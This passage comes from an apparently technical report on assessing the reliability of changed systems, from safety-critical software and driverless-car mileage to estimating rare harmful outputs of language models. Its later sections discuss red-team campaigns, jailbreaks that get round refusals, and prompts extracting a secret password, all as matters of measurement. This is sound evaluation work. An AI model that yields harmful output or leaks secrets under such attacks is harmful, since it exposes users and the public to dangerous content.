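The error is smaller in a more realistic case. Littlewood and colleagues describe an assessor who has a smooth probability distribution for A's pfd, with a mean of about 0.001, and is certain that B is no worse than A. After 100,000 failure-free tests of B, the worst-case probability that B fails on the next demand is 0.000026. Using A's distribution directly for B gives about 0.000009, roughly a third of that.

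If the assessor has a 10 percent doubt about the change, the worst case after 100,000 tests rises to 0.000114. A classical test that ignored A could support that figure as an upper limit, with 99 percent confidence, after only about 40,000 tests. The two claims are not quite the same, but taking the old record into account can require more testing than ignoring it. The 10 percent doubt effectively cancels the best 10 percent of A's possibilities, so the worst case cannot fall below about 0.000086, and further tests lower it very little once it is close to that floor.

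### Claims that a system is "proven in use"

A system's record can become less relevant even if the system stays the same, because its environment may change. Manufacturers who sell an existing product for a new use often argue that it is "proven in use". The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions.

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think one can reasonably object that this rule is too strict. A small change can drastically reduce reliability, but it rarely does, so the old evidence remains somewhat relevant. They extend the earlier method by letting A and B stand for any two combinations of system and environment, so B can be a new version in the old environment or the same version in a new one.

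Stress testing is one of their examples. Let tᵢ be the share of demands that belong to type i, and qᵢ the chance that the system fails on a demand of that type. Its pfd is then

t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ.

Suppose a system fails on one in a hundred hard demands and one in 100,000 easy ones. If half the demands in a test are hard, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) in the test is about 0.005. If only one demand in a hundred is hard in service, its pfd there is about 0.00011. A good test result therefore supports a claim about service, provided that the testers know which demands are hard and have changed nothing else.

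Engineers can be badly wrong about which environment is harder. The makers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, a device that tracks the rocket's motion. Littlewood and colleagues cite this reuse as a case where people wrongly believed the new environment was no worse than the old one. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number in the platform's software became too large for the space the programmers had allowed for it.

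Salako and colleagues also consider a company that has tested a driverless car in city A and wants to use it in city B. The company is 90 percent confident that the car's chance of causing a death is no more than one in ten billion per mile in each city. It wants 95 percent confidence that the chance in B is below one in a hundred million, roughly the rate for human drivers. With no evidence from A, the car would have to drive 75.5 million miles in B without a death.

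Suppose the company is 95 percent confident that the car is no more dangerous in B than in A. The table applies the paper's formula to a car that has not yet driven in B.

| Miles in A without a death | Worst-case confidence that the car meets its target in B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% |
| 460 million | 94.1% |
| 10 billion | 86.2% |
| 100 billion | under 0.1% |

Safe driving in A at first raises confidence in B, but as the safe record grows, it eventually destroys that confidence. This is because the company's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that the car is almost perfectly safe in A but just dangerous enough in B to miss the target. The longer the safe record in A, the more it favours this possibility over the others. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable, and advise assessors who get this kind of result to check whether the evidence supports a further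 statement that would exclude it.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found a suitable statement, which they call unconditional improvement, meaning that the assessor has the same confidence in the change however good A turns out to be. This is reasonable if, for example, B is A with an independent safety device added, since B should then fail only on demands on which A would also have failed. It is less reasonable if B is a new program written by a better method. Programs written by that method may beat older ones 95 percent of the time, but if A is exceptionally good, B is less likely to beat it.

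With unconditional improvement, a longer record of A no longer reduces confidence in B. In the two-city example, the worst-case confidence in B levels off at 95 percent, the company's confidence in improvement. An unlimited record in A therefore raises confidence as much as driving 75.5 million miles in B, which would also have taken it from 90 to 95 percent. To reach 99 percent, the company would still have to drive another 167 million miles in B.

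A record from different operating conditions can be worth even less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to a car that drives in one city through winter and then summer with the same software. Difficult conditions make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving in the example, so the paper assumes 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure can then replace only about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less. The paper leaves software changes for future work.

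### What could justify high confidence in a change

All these results depend on c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of nobody who had estimated it in practice. For the repair of a fault, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, because programmers intend their repairs to help and succeed more often than not. A value of 0.5 is enough for a modest claim followed by a thousand tests, but far too low to justify relying on A's record with little testing of B.

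A team's history could support a higher figure. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development method that has always worked so far. If an assessor starts with no opinion about its success rate, then after n successes in n attempts the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Twenty changes in a row that made nothing worse would justify about 95 percent confidence that the next one will make nothing worse either. Reaching 99 percent would take 98 such changes, and 99.9 percent would take 998. These figures hold only if the next change resembles the earlier ones and the team knows that each earlier change did no harm. Knowing that requires the long period of operation that Littlewood and Strigini wanted after every fix. A team that counts a change as successful because nobody complained in the first month has learned little about rare failures.

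Littlewood and colleagues point out that a new part can follow its specification more reliably than the old one and still make the system worse. This can happen because the specification may not describe what the rest of the system needs. Popov (2013), in *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, divides an upgraded system into the unchanged remainder, two new channels that back each other up, and the interface that connects them to the rest. The remainder has its old record, and the new channels may have good records from use elsewhere, but the interface is new and has no record.

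Combining these records is difficult. Each of the four parts can succeed or fail on a demand, which gives 16 possible outcomes. A full prior belief must cover the probabilities of 15 of them, including how each depends on the others. If the assessor assumes that the interface is perfect, it need only cover seven probabilities. Popov thinks this assumption may be fairly easy to justify when the connection is trivial or when engineers can test it exhaustively. Otherwise, the assumption leaves out of the analysis the part of the system that the assessor knows least about.

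Engineers can also compare the two versions directly. B can fail on a demand only if A would also have failed on it or if the versions give different answers. If d is the probability that they differ on a random demand, then

pfd of B ≤ pfd of A + d.

To estimate d, the engineers run both versions on the same inputs and count the differences, with the old version serving as the test oracle. If 30,000 realistic demands produce no difference, they can be 95 percent confident that d is below one in 10,000. The comparison needs as many demands as an ordinary failure-free test, but each one takes much less work to check. A firm that has stored the inputs from years of service could replay them through the new version in days. Replay would work even for a flight controller, as long as the answers and their timing matched exactly, because the aircraft would then have responded in the same way.

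Comparing the two versions' answers works best when the change is not supposed to alter them, such as when engineers move a program to a new computer. If the engineers intend some answers to change, somebody has to judge each difference.

The most valuable evidence may be an analysis of how much of the system the change can affect. In the simplest calculation, almost all of the worst case came from assuming that a bad change makes B fail on every demand. Suppose that engineers can show that the changed code runs on only one demand in 10,000 and cannot affect any other demand. Even if the new code always fails, B's pfd is then at most 0.0011. With p_A at 0.001 and c still at 0.9, the worst case becomes

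0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0011 = 0.00101,

compared with 0.1009 before. The assessor is no more confident that the change is good, but a bad change can now do only limited harm.

The argument therefore depends on the analysis. If there is a 1 percent chance that the engineers overlooked a way the new code could affect the rest of the system, such as a shared block of memory, the worst case rises again to about 0.011. Separate hardware and protected memory, which Littlewood and Strigini recommended for stepwise improvement, make such an oversight less likely, but engineers must build them in before making the change.

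## Driverless cars: service data from software that keeps changing

Driverless taxis have driven far enough in several American cities for analysts to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Their service is probably the largest attempt so far to demonstrate low failure rates through accumulated use. But their makers have kept changing the software, so the total mileage combines miles driven by many different versions.

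### How far the cars must drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. They wrote the report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. The formula for failure-free tests works for miles as well as hours, so showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes

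3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars, and had driven 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

A real fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash, and its owner will then want to estimate its death rate. At 95 percent confidence, the relative error of a count of x events is about 1.96/√x, so an estimate accurate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. The table also gives Kalra and Paddock's distances for less serious outcomes. Its last row gives the distances needed for an 80 percent chance of showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers, assuming they really are.

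| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and called for other test methods, pilot studies and rules that adapt as evidence comes in. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a mailing list on system safety, suggested that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from killing anyone, and a fleet needs only about a million miles to show that it crashes no more often than people do. We can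 infer death rates from crash rates only if a driverless car's crashes are fatal about as often as a human driver's.

### The record in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences, and include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

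| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The first two rows contain plenty of events. The third contains only three crashes on Waymo's side, but the difference is so large that the small count hardly matters. At 95 percent confidence, three observed crashes are compatible with an underlying average from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85 percent below 58.

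Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even driving that distance without a death would fall just short of showing with 95 percent confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45 percent chance of being in a fatal crash within its first 275 million miles. These distances are rough, since the national rate includes many kinds of road where Waymo rarely drives.

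The comparison with human drivers also depends on how Waymo adjusts the human crash data. About a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including one in 2025 that covered the first 56.7 million miles.

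The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than the human rate, and its rate of crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68 percent lower. The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would report, and they counted only 22 percent of the 736 incidents that operators of automated vehicles had reported.

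Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4 percent higher. The type of road also matters. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

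Together, these analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers where Waymo operates. Nobody can make this comparison for other companies' cars, because those companies don't have to disclose how far their cars drive.

### Adding up miles from different releases

Most of Waymo's analysis pools every driverless mile, regardless of the car's software and hardware. Waymo says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often pool cars from several manufacturers. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so much.

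If release i has driven mᵢ miles and has crash rate λᵢ, the pooled record estimates the average

(m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + … + mₙλₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

This is the right figure for working out how many injuries the fleet has avoided so far. Anyone who uses it as the crash rate of the current release assumes that this release is no worse than the average of its predecessors.

The average can hide a bad release. Suppose Waymo's next release drives 20 million miles and causes serious-injury crashes as often as human drivers do. It would cause about four, more than doubling Waymo's total, but the pooled record would still show 88 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers have.

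Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, testing it against a set of acceptance criteria before deployment. It then uses the service record to check whether this process works. This is a sensible use of pooled data, because a company's history of good releases gives some reason to trust its next one, unless it has recently changed how it tests.

The strictest alternative is Littlewood's rule of counting only the miles driven since the last change. At Waymo's average rate, a release that has driven 10 million miles should have had about seven injury crashes. If the release had doubled that rate, an analyst who raised the alarm at 12 or more crashes would have about a two in three chance of detecting the increase. Serious injuries are much harder to monitor. A release that caused them ten times as often as its predecessors would have a one in three chance of causing none in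 10 million miles.

An analyst can't safely assume that serious crashes rise and fall with common ones, because the proportion of crashes that are serious depends on who or what is driving. In Waymo's own figures, about one in 18 of the injury crashes expected from human drivers would involve a serious injury or death, compared with about one in 60 of Waymo's. A software change could alter this proportion too. For example, a new release might brake earlier and have fewer minor collisions, yet handle one rare high-speed situation much worse.

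An assessor can also give partial credit to miles driven before a change, based on how confident they are that the change is an improvement. But counting more of these miles soon stops helping, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found for winter driving.

### Using past miles to justify the next ones

A company can justify letting a car drive for another month without showing that it will be safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applied this idea to aircraft. A new type might make only a thousand test flights before certification, and the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, according to the paper. Nobody can predict millions of safe flights from a thousand. But regulators may need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and those months then provide evidence for the next six.

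Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how much further a car with a safe record can drive at a chosen level of confidence in its safety. They call this distance the confidence horizon. Their simplest calculation starts with the probability of perfection, P, which here means the probability that the car has no faults that could cause an accident.

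Let x be the probability that a faulty car would have completed the past distance without an accident, and let the next stage be k times as long as that distance. The probability of completing the next stage safely is then

[P + (1 − P)x^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

As in other conservative calculations, the assessor uses the least favourable x.

If P is 90 percent and k is 5, the answer is 94 percent. A fleet that has driven a million miles without an accident therefore has at most a 6 percent chance of one in the next five million. Before the first million miles, the assessor could have said only that the chance was no more than 10 percent. The safe record adds some confidence, but most of it comes from the assessor's initial belief. The table shows how much initial belief Bishop and colleagues require for 95 percent confidence in the next stage.

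| Length of the next stage, compared with the past distance | Initial belief needed |
|---|---|
| 4% as long | 7% |
| 20% as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

Short stages rely mostly on the record, while very long ones rely almost entirely on the initial belief. A cautious company can therefore start with short stages and lengthen them as its record grows.

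The horizon is shorter in calendar time if the fleet is growing. With a constant fleet and k at 5, one safe year supports five more. If the manufacturer adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, and one safe year supports only about 1.45 more years (√6 − 1). Opening a second factory would shorten the horizon further, so the company may have to expand more slowly to keep the risk at its accepted level.

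### When the bootstrapping argument applies

A 90 percent belief that a vehicle has no dangerous faults may be reasonable for a mining truck that only needs to stop when something is in its way, but Bishop and colleagues don't consider it reasonable for a car on public roads. For cars, they suggest instead using confidence that the accident rate is too low to matter during the next stage.

In their example, a company is 80 percent confident that its car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and will accept a 10 percent risk of an accident in each stage. Each stage can then cover up to three times the total distance driven before it. The company runs one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine, with each car driving 10,000 kilometres a month. If there are no accidents, these 130,000 kilometres are enough to support about four more months with nine cars.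 The factor of three is a good approximation for roughly the first million kilometres. After that, even a car that meets the target has a noticeable chance of an accident.

The argument also makes the usual assumptions that the chance of an accident stays constant and that future trips resemble past ones. A single accident removes all the confidence, because the calculation relies on the car having no relevant faults. Losing all confidence is reasonable after a very early accident. But a car that just meets a target of one accident in 100 million kilometres has a 10 percent chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres, and a 50 percent chance in its first 70 million. Ordinary statistics can be used once there have been many accidents, but Bishop and colleagues left cases with only one or a few to future research.

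The initial belief is the weakest point. Developers can be very wrong about a system they have checked carefully. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

*SCSC Talk* (2022), a talk abstract on the blog Safe Autonomy, objects that bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk, whether it relies on accident-free test miles alone or on a belief that the car is "probably perfect". The objection has force because, in the example with an 80 percent belief, there is a 20 percent chance that the car doesn't meet its target, and the company may discover this only when the car hits somebody. The calculation limits the probability of an accident, but the people near the test cars did not choose the limit. The speaker proposes bootstrapping instead on the safety case, the structured argument and evidence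 that a system is safe enough to use.

### After an update

The formula requires the car to stay the same, but Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that self-driving cars on public roads change often, so their method applies only between upgrades. The horizon is always a multiple of the distance already driven, so if that distance restarts at zero with a new release, the horizon does too.

The company can still count the earlier miles as if the new release had driven them if it can convincingly show that the update does not make the car less safe. Any error will then be on the cautious side. In practice the company will have some doubt about each update, and Bishop and colleagues left open how to allow for it in their calculation. These doubts accumulate, so if every monthly update independently has a 1 percent chance of making the car less safe, there is an 11 percent chance that at least one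 of the year's twelve will. Repairs made after an accident can also make the car less safe. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to fix a machine learning system may make its failure rate go up and down without any lasting improvement.

Companies often release an update to a few cars first. According to *SCSC Talk*, this has the same problem as bootstrapping. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and 1 percent of its cars try a new release for a week, those cars will drive 40,000 miles. If the release causes serious injuries ten times as often as Waymo's average, the trial has about a 0.4 percent chance of including one. The trial limits how many people a bad release can hurt in its first week, and it may reveal a fault that makes cars stop or swerve every day, but it gives almost no evidence about serious injuries.

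For very rare failures, the company depends mainly on what it did before the release, including simulated driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, compared with just over 20 million on real roads. A simulator can rerun all those miles on every new release, but the results are only as good as its imitation of the road.

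## Estimating rare failures of AI models

A language model is much cheaper to test than a car, because its developer can send it thousands of prompts and have a second program judge the answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations typically contain only hundreds to thousands of queries. But the released model may answer billions of queries a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen thousands of times daily.

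### How many clean trials justify a release

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce something harmful, such as instructions for a poison. The harm rate is the share of trials in which they succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many trials without a harmful answer would justify releasing the model.

The calculation compares an unacceptable model, whose harm rate is p, with an acceptable one, whose rate is half that. After n clean trials, the odds that the model is unacceptable are multiplied by

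Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

How small Λ must be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. If the odds before the test were O, the developer needs OΛ ≤ 1/L, which gives the decision threshold

Λ ≤ 1/(LO), and therefore n ≥ ln(LO) / ln[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)] ≈ 2 ln(LO) / p.

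The table shows Kaur's results next to the usual requirement for 95 percent confidence. Kaur's results assume even starting odds and that a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a delay.

| Harm rate p | Clean trials to justify release | Clean trials for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

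The figures for release are about three times as large as those for 95 percent confidence. The costs require a hundredfold change in the odds, whereas 95 percent confidence allows an unacceptable model a one in twenty chance of passing, and this difference raises the number of trials by about half. The number then doubles because the acceptable model also causes harm sometimes, which makes a clean result weaker evidence that a model is acceptable. If the acceptable model never caused harm, about 460 trials would be enough at a rate of 1 in 100.

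The number of clean trials needed also depends on the starting odds. A developer who already thinks the model is nine times as likely to be acceptable as not needs only about 480 at that rate, instead of 915. As with conservative Bayesian inference, initial confidence replaces some of the testing, and someone has to justify that confidence.

A model can easily fail the test even if its harm rate is below the limit. With a harm rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit in the third row, a model has only a 1 percent chance of completing 92,097 trials without a harmful answer. For a 95 percent chance, its harm rate would have to be about 1 in 1.8 million.

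Kaur compares these requirements with eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Such a result would reduce a 50 percent suspicion only to about 44 percent, compared with about 7 percent for a harm rate of 1 in 100. Kaur therefore concludes that benchmarks provide good evidence about common harms but are far too small for rare ones.

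These calculations count every prompt as an independent trial, but benchmarks often include many versions of the same request. If each request has 25 versions and the correlation between their results is 0.1, Kaur's approximation divides the effective number of trials by 3.4. The third row would then require about 313,000 prompts. Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same difficulty. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts, with five answers to each, and reported problems with four prompts. Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the share of harmful answers from this, because Anthropic counted prompts rather than answers.

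Skilled attackers can provide evidence much faster. Suppose that a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unacceptable models and only 10 percent of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and three unsuccessful campaigns are enough to meet the threshold of 0.01. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because they choose each prompt based on the last answer.

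The difficulty is establishing the two percentages. Testers can estimate the first by attacking a model they know to be harmful, but Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result. The second is harder to estimate and matters just as much, because a campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of harmful models and 90 percent of harmless ones provides no evidence when it fails.

### Making failures happen more often

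Importance sampling can estimate a rare failure's probability from fewer trials. The tester runs more of the cases in which the failure is likely, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

A driving simulator shows how this works. Suppose that a pedestrian steps in front of a car on one trip in 100,000, and that the car hits one in fifty of these pedestrians. An unmodified simulator would need five million trips, on average, to produce one collision. The tester can instead make a pedestrian step out on half the simulated trips, so that one trip in a hundred ends in a collision. Since these encounters are now 50,000 times as common as on the road, each collision counts as only 1/50,000 of a collision. The estimate is then

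1/100 × 1/50,000 = 1 in 5 million,

which is correct, and the first collision takes only about a hundred trips to appear.

Let p(x) be the real probability of case x and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x) and divides the total weight by the number of trials.

Language models suit this method because they assign an explicit probability to each possible answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a particular query. The tester makes an unsafe version of the model by shifting the numbers inside its network, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to match the original model's probabilities.

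Using importance sampling to search for rare inputs is harder. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often small language models would produce a particular token (a word or part of one). Importance sampling was more accurate than a method that extrapolated from the model's internal numbers, and both were better than ordinary random sampling. But Wu and Hilton warn that importance sampling will probably fail if no search can find an input that triggers the output.

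*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, the search often finds nothing, so the estimate is zero. This could easily be mistaken for evidence of safety, although it may only reflect a poor search.

Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate even when it produces many failures. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that the modified test must cover every region where failures occur, which usually requires knowledge the tester lacks.

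Suppose the simulated car also fails to notice a white lorry against a bright sky, and hits one on about one trip in a million. The tester doesn't know about this and makes only pedestrians more common. 100,000 simulated trips will produce about 1,000 collisions with pedestrians, enough to estimate their rate to within about 6 percent. But there is about a 90 percent chance that none of the trips will include a collision with a lorry. In that case, the tester would report a collision rate of one in five million with a small margin of error, when the true rate is six times as high.

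Wu and Hilton tested an alternative to searching for a bad input. It fits a probability distribution to the model's activations, the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. One version splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines the parts across inputs, so 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations.

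This treats the two parts as independent, much as engineers once treated the failures of separately written programs. The mathematics guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Parulekar and Liu find that the resulting error mostly makes rare outputs seem more likely than they are, which is at least safer than making them seem less likely.

### Approaching a failure in stages

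Subset simulation replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on are conditions that each include the next, ending with the failure F, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the condition before it).

Five stages with a probability of one in ten each give a total probability of one in 100,000. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that 20,000 samples per stage, or about 100,000 altogether, are roughly enough to estimate such a probability. Estimating it to within about 10 percent by ordinary random sampling would take 10 million samples.

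The tester first runs 20,000 random inputs and scores each by how close it came to failure. The first threshold is the score that only the top tenth exceed. The tester then makes small random changes to the inputs above this threshold, keeping only changes that leave them above it, until there are 20,000 inputs again. The top tenth of these set the next threshold, and the process repeats. At the last stage, the tester counts how many inputs cross the line that defines failure, then multiplies their share by one tenth for each earlier stage to estimate the failure rate.

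The estimate depends on how the score is defined. For a beam, the score could be the load divided by the load that would break it. An AI model's harmful answers have no such obvious measure, so Wang and colleagues use labelled examples of failures and normal behaviour. A neural network represents each example as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the score measures how close a new point is to the failures. The method assumes that failures and normal cases occupy distinguishable regions of this space.

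Wang and colleagues first checked SCARCE on a program that recognises handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, they estimated how often small distortions would change the program's answer, and compared the estimate with the results of a million random distortions. The true rate averaged about 4.03 in 1,000, and SCARCE's estimates were almost exactly right. An older form of subset simulation gave 9.6 in 1,000. But a failure that happens four times in a thousand isn't very rare, and ordinary sampling could estimate its rate to within 10 percent with about 25,000 trials per image.

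The second check concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusal to give harmful answers. An automated attacker succeeded against a small open model in 5 to 25 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues turned this into a rare event by assuming that only a small fraction of users are attackers, for example one in a thousand, and multiplying that fraction by the attacker's success rate. SCARCE's estimates differed from the resulting probabilities by 2.6 percent on average. But the probabilities were themselves uncertain by about 28 percent, so the close agreement is weaker evidence of SCARCE's accuracy than it seems. Neither check involved an attack that worked only once in 100,000 attempts.

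For jailbreaks, the method actually estimates how often an answer falls into a region that contains many known failures. Wang and colleagues convert this into a failure probability by

P(failure) = P(region) × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of answers in the region that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that lie in the region. They measure both on labelled data. When they tried a different style of attack with the old values, the error was about 42 percent. Measuring the values again reduced it to 2.9 percent. A developer who changes the model would presumably have to repeat the measurement as well. If the labelled data contain no example of some kind of failure, recall will look better than it is, and the final estimate will leave that kind out.

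The method's mathematical guarantee is that, with 95 percent confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the probability that the simulation is estimating. A developer who wants to release a model needs a limit on how far the estimate might be too low, which the guarantee doesn't provide.

Subset simulation does not work for a fault if no passing input is closer to triggering it than any other. In the leap-year program, 28 February is no closer to failure than 10 June, so keeping the top tenth of dates by any score based on known failures brings the tester no closer to 29 February. If a fault affects one input in ten million and the score is unrelated to it, 100,000 samples have about a 1 percent chance of including a failing input, the same as with random sampling. The overflowing counter in the Boeing 787 would be easier to find because its value rises steadily towards failure, but a tester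 who knew to use that value as the score would have little need for the simulation.

Parulekar and Liu avoid the need for labelled failures by running a similar procedure on a language model's activations. Their score measures how close the target token comes to being the model's first choice. They sample from a distribution fitted to the activations, so the accuracy of the result is limited by the fit. In tests on models with one, two and four layers, their method usually did better than an older one that recombines activations, provided underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. If underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

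### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it on another attempt, because its output is partly random. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in an evaluation but works after a million attempts in use. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict these rare successes from the failed attempts.

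They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on a given attempt. Even if no test query produces a harmful answer, some have much higher probabilities than others. To predict the highest probability among a much larger number of queries, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of S falls approximately in a straight line at high scores:

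ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that about one query in n should exceed.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it does so with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

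Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces the harmful output) among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some misses were very large.

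These forecasts extend to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the data cover. Jones and colleagues think the method could reach billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. But that is at least a million times as many as a starting sample of 1,000, and nobody could check the result before release. Butler and Finelli's line through the faults of program A1 showed how much such an extension depends on the few points at the start.

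In place of the missing data, the method assumes that the worst queries in the test already lie on the line that describes the worst queries in use. Schwarzer and Niekum analysed what happens when this assumption is false. The forecast is usually too high, which is the safer error. But if a rare group of queries is much more dangerous than the rest and the test misses it, the forecast can be far too low.

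In one experiment, a simulated robot had to cross a small grid without stepping on traps. About 0.15 percent of the layouts were densely filled with traps, and the rest had none. With about 100 layouts in the test and 2,000 in use, the test had an 86 percent chance of containing no dangerous layout, and the robot had a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one in use.

In an illustrative example, a language model had to keep a password secret. The forecast implied that the most effective of about 2,000 prompts had a 35 percent probability of extracting the password. The true probability was 93 percent.

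Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the models to make their failures more predictable. At first this often made a model more predictable by making it worse, so they blocked changes that would increase the risk on any task. In the password experiment, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst prompts became much less effective. This is promising for known dangers, but the training data included examples of the rare, dangerous prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can make an unknown kind of failure predictable.

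The scores may not reflect an isolated fault. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular phrase, every prompt without the phrase may have an elicitation probability of practically zero. The ten highest scores then come from unrelated weaknesses, and the line fitted to them predicts only failures caused by those weaknesses.

### When use differs from the test

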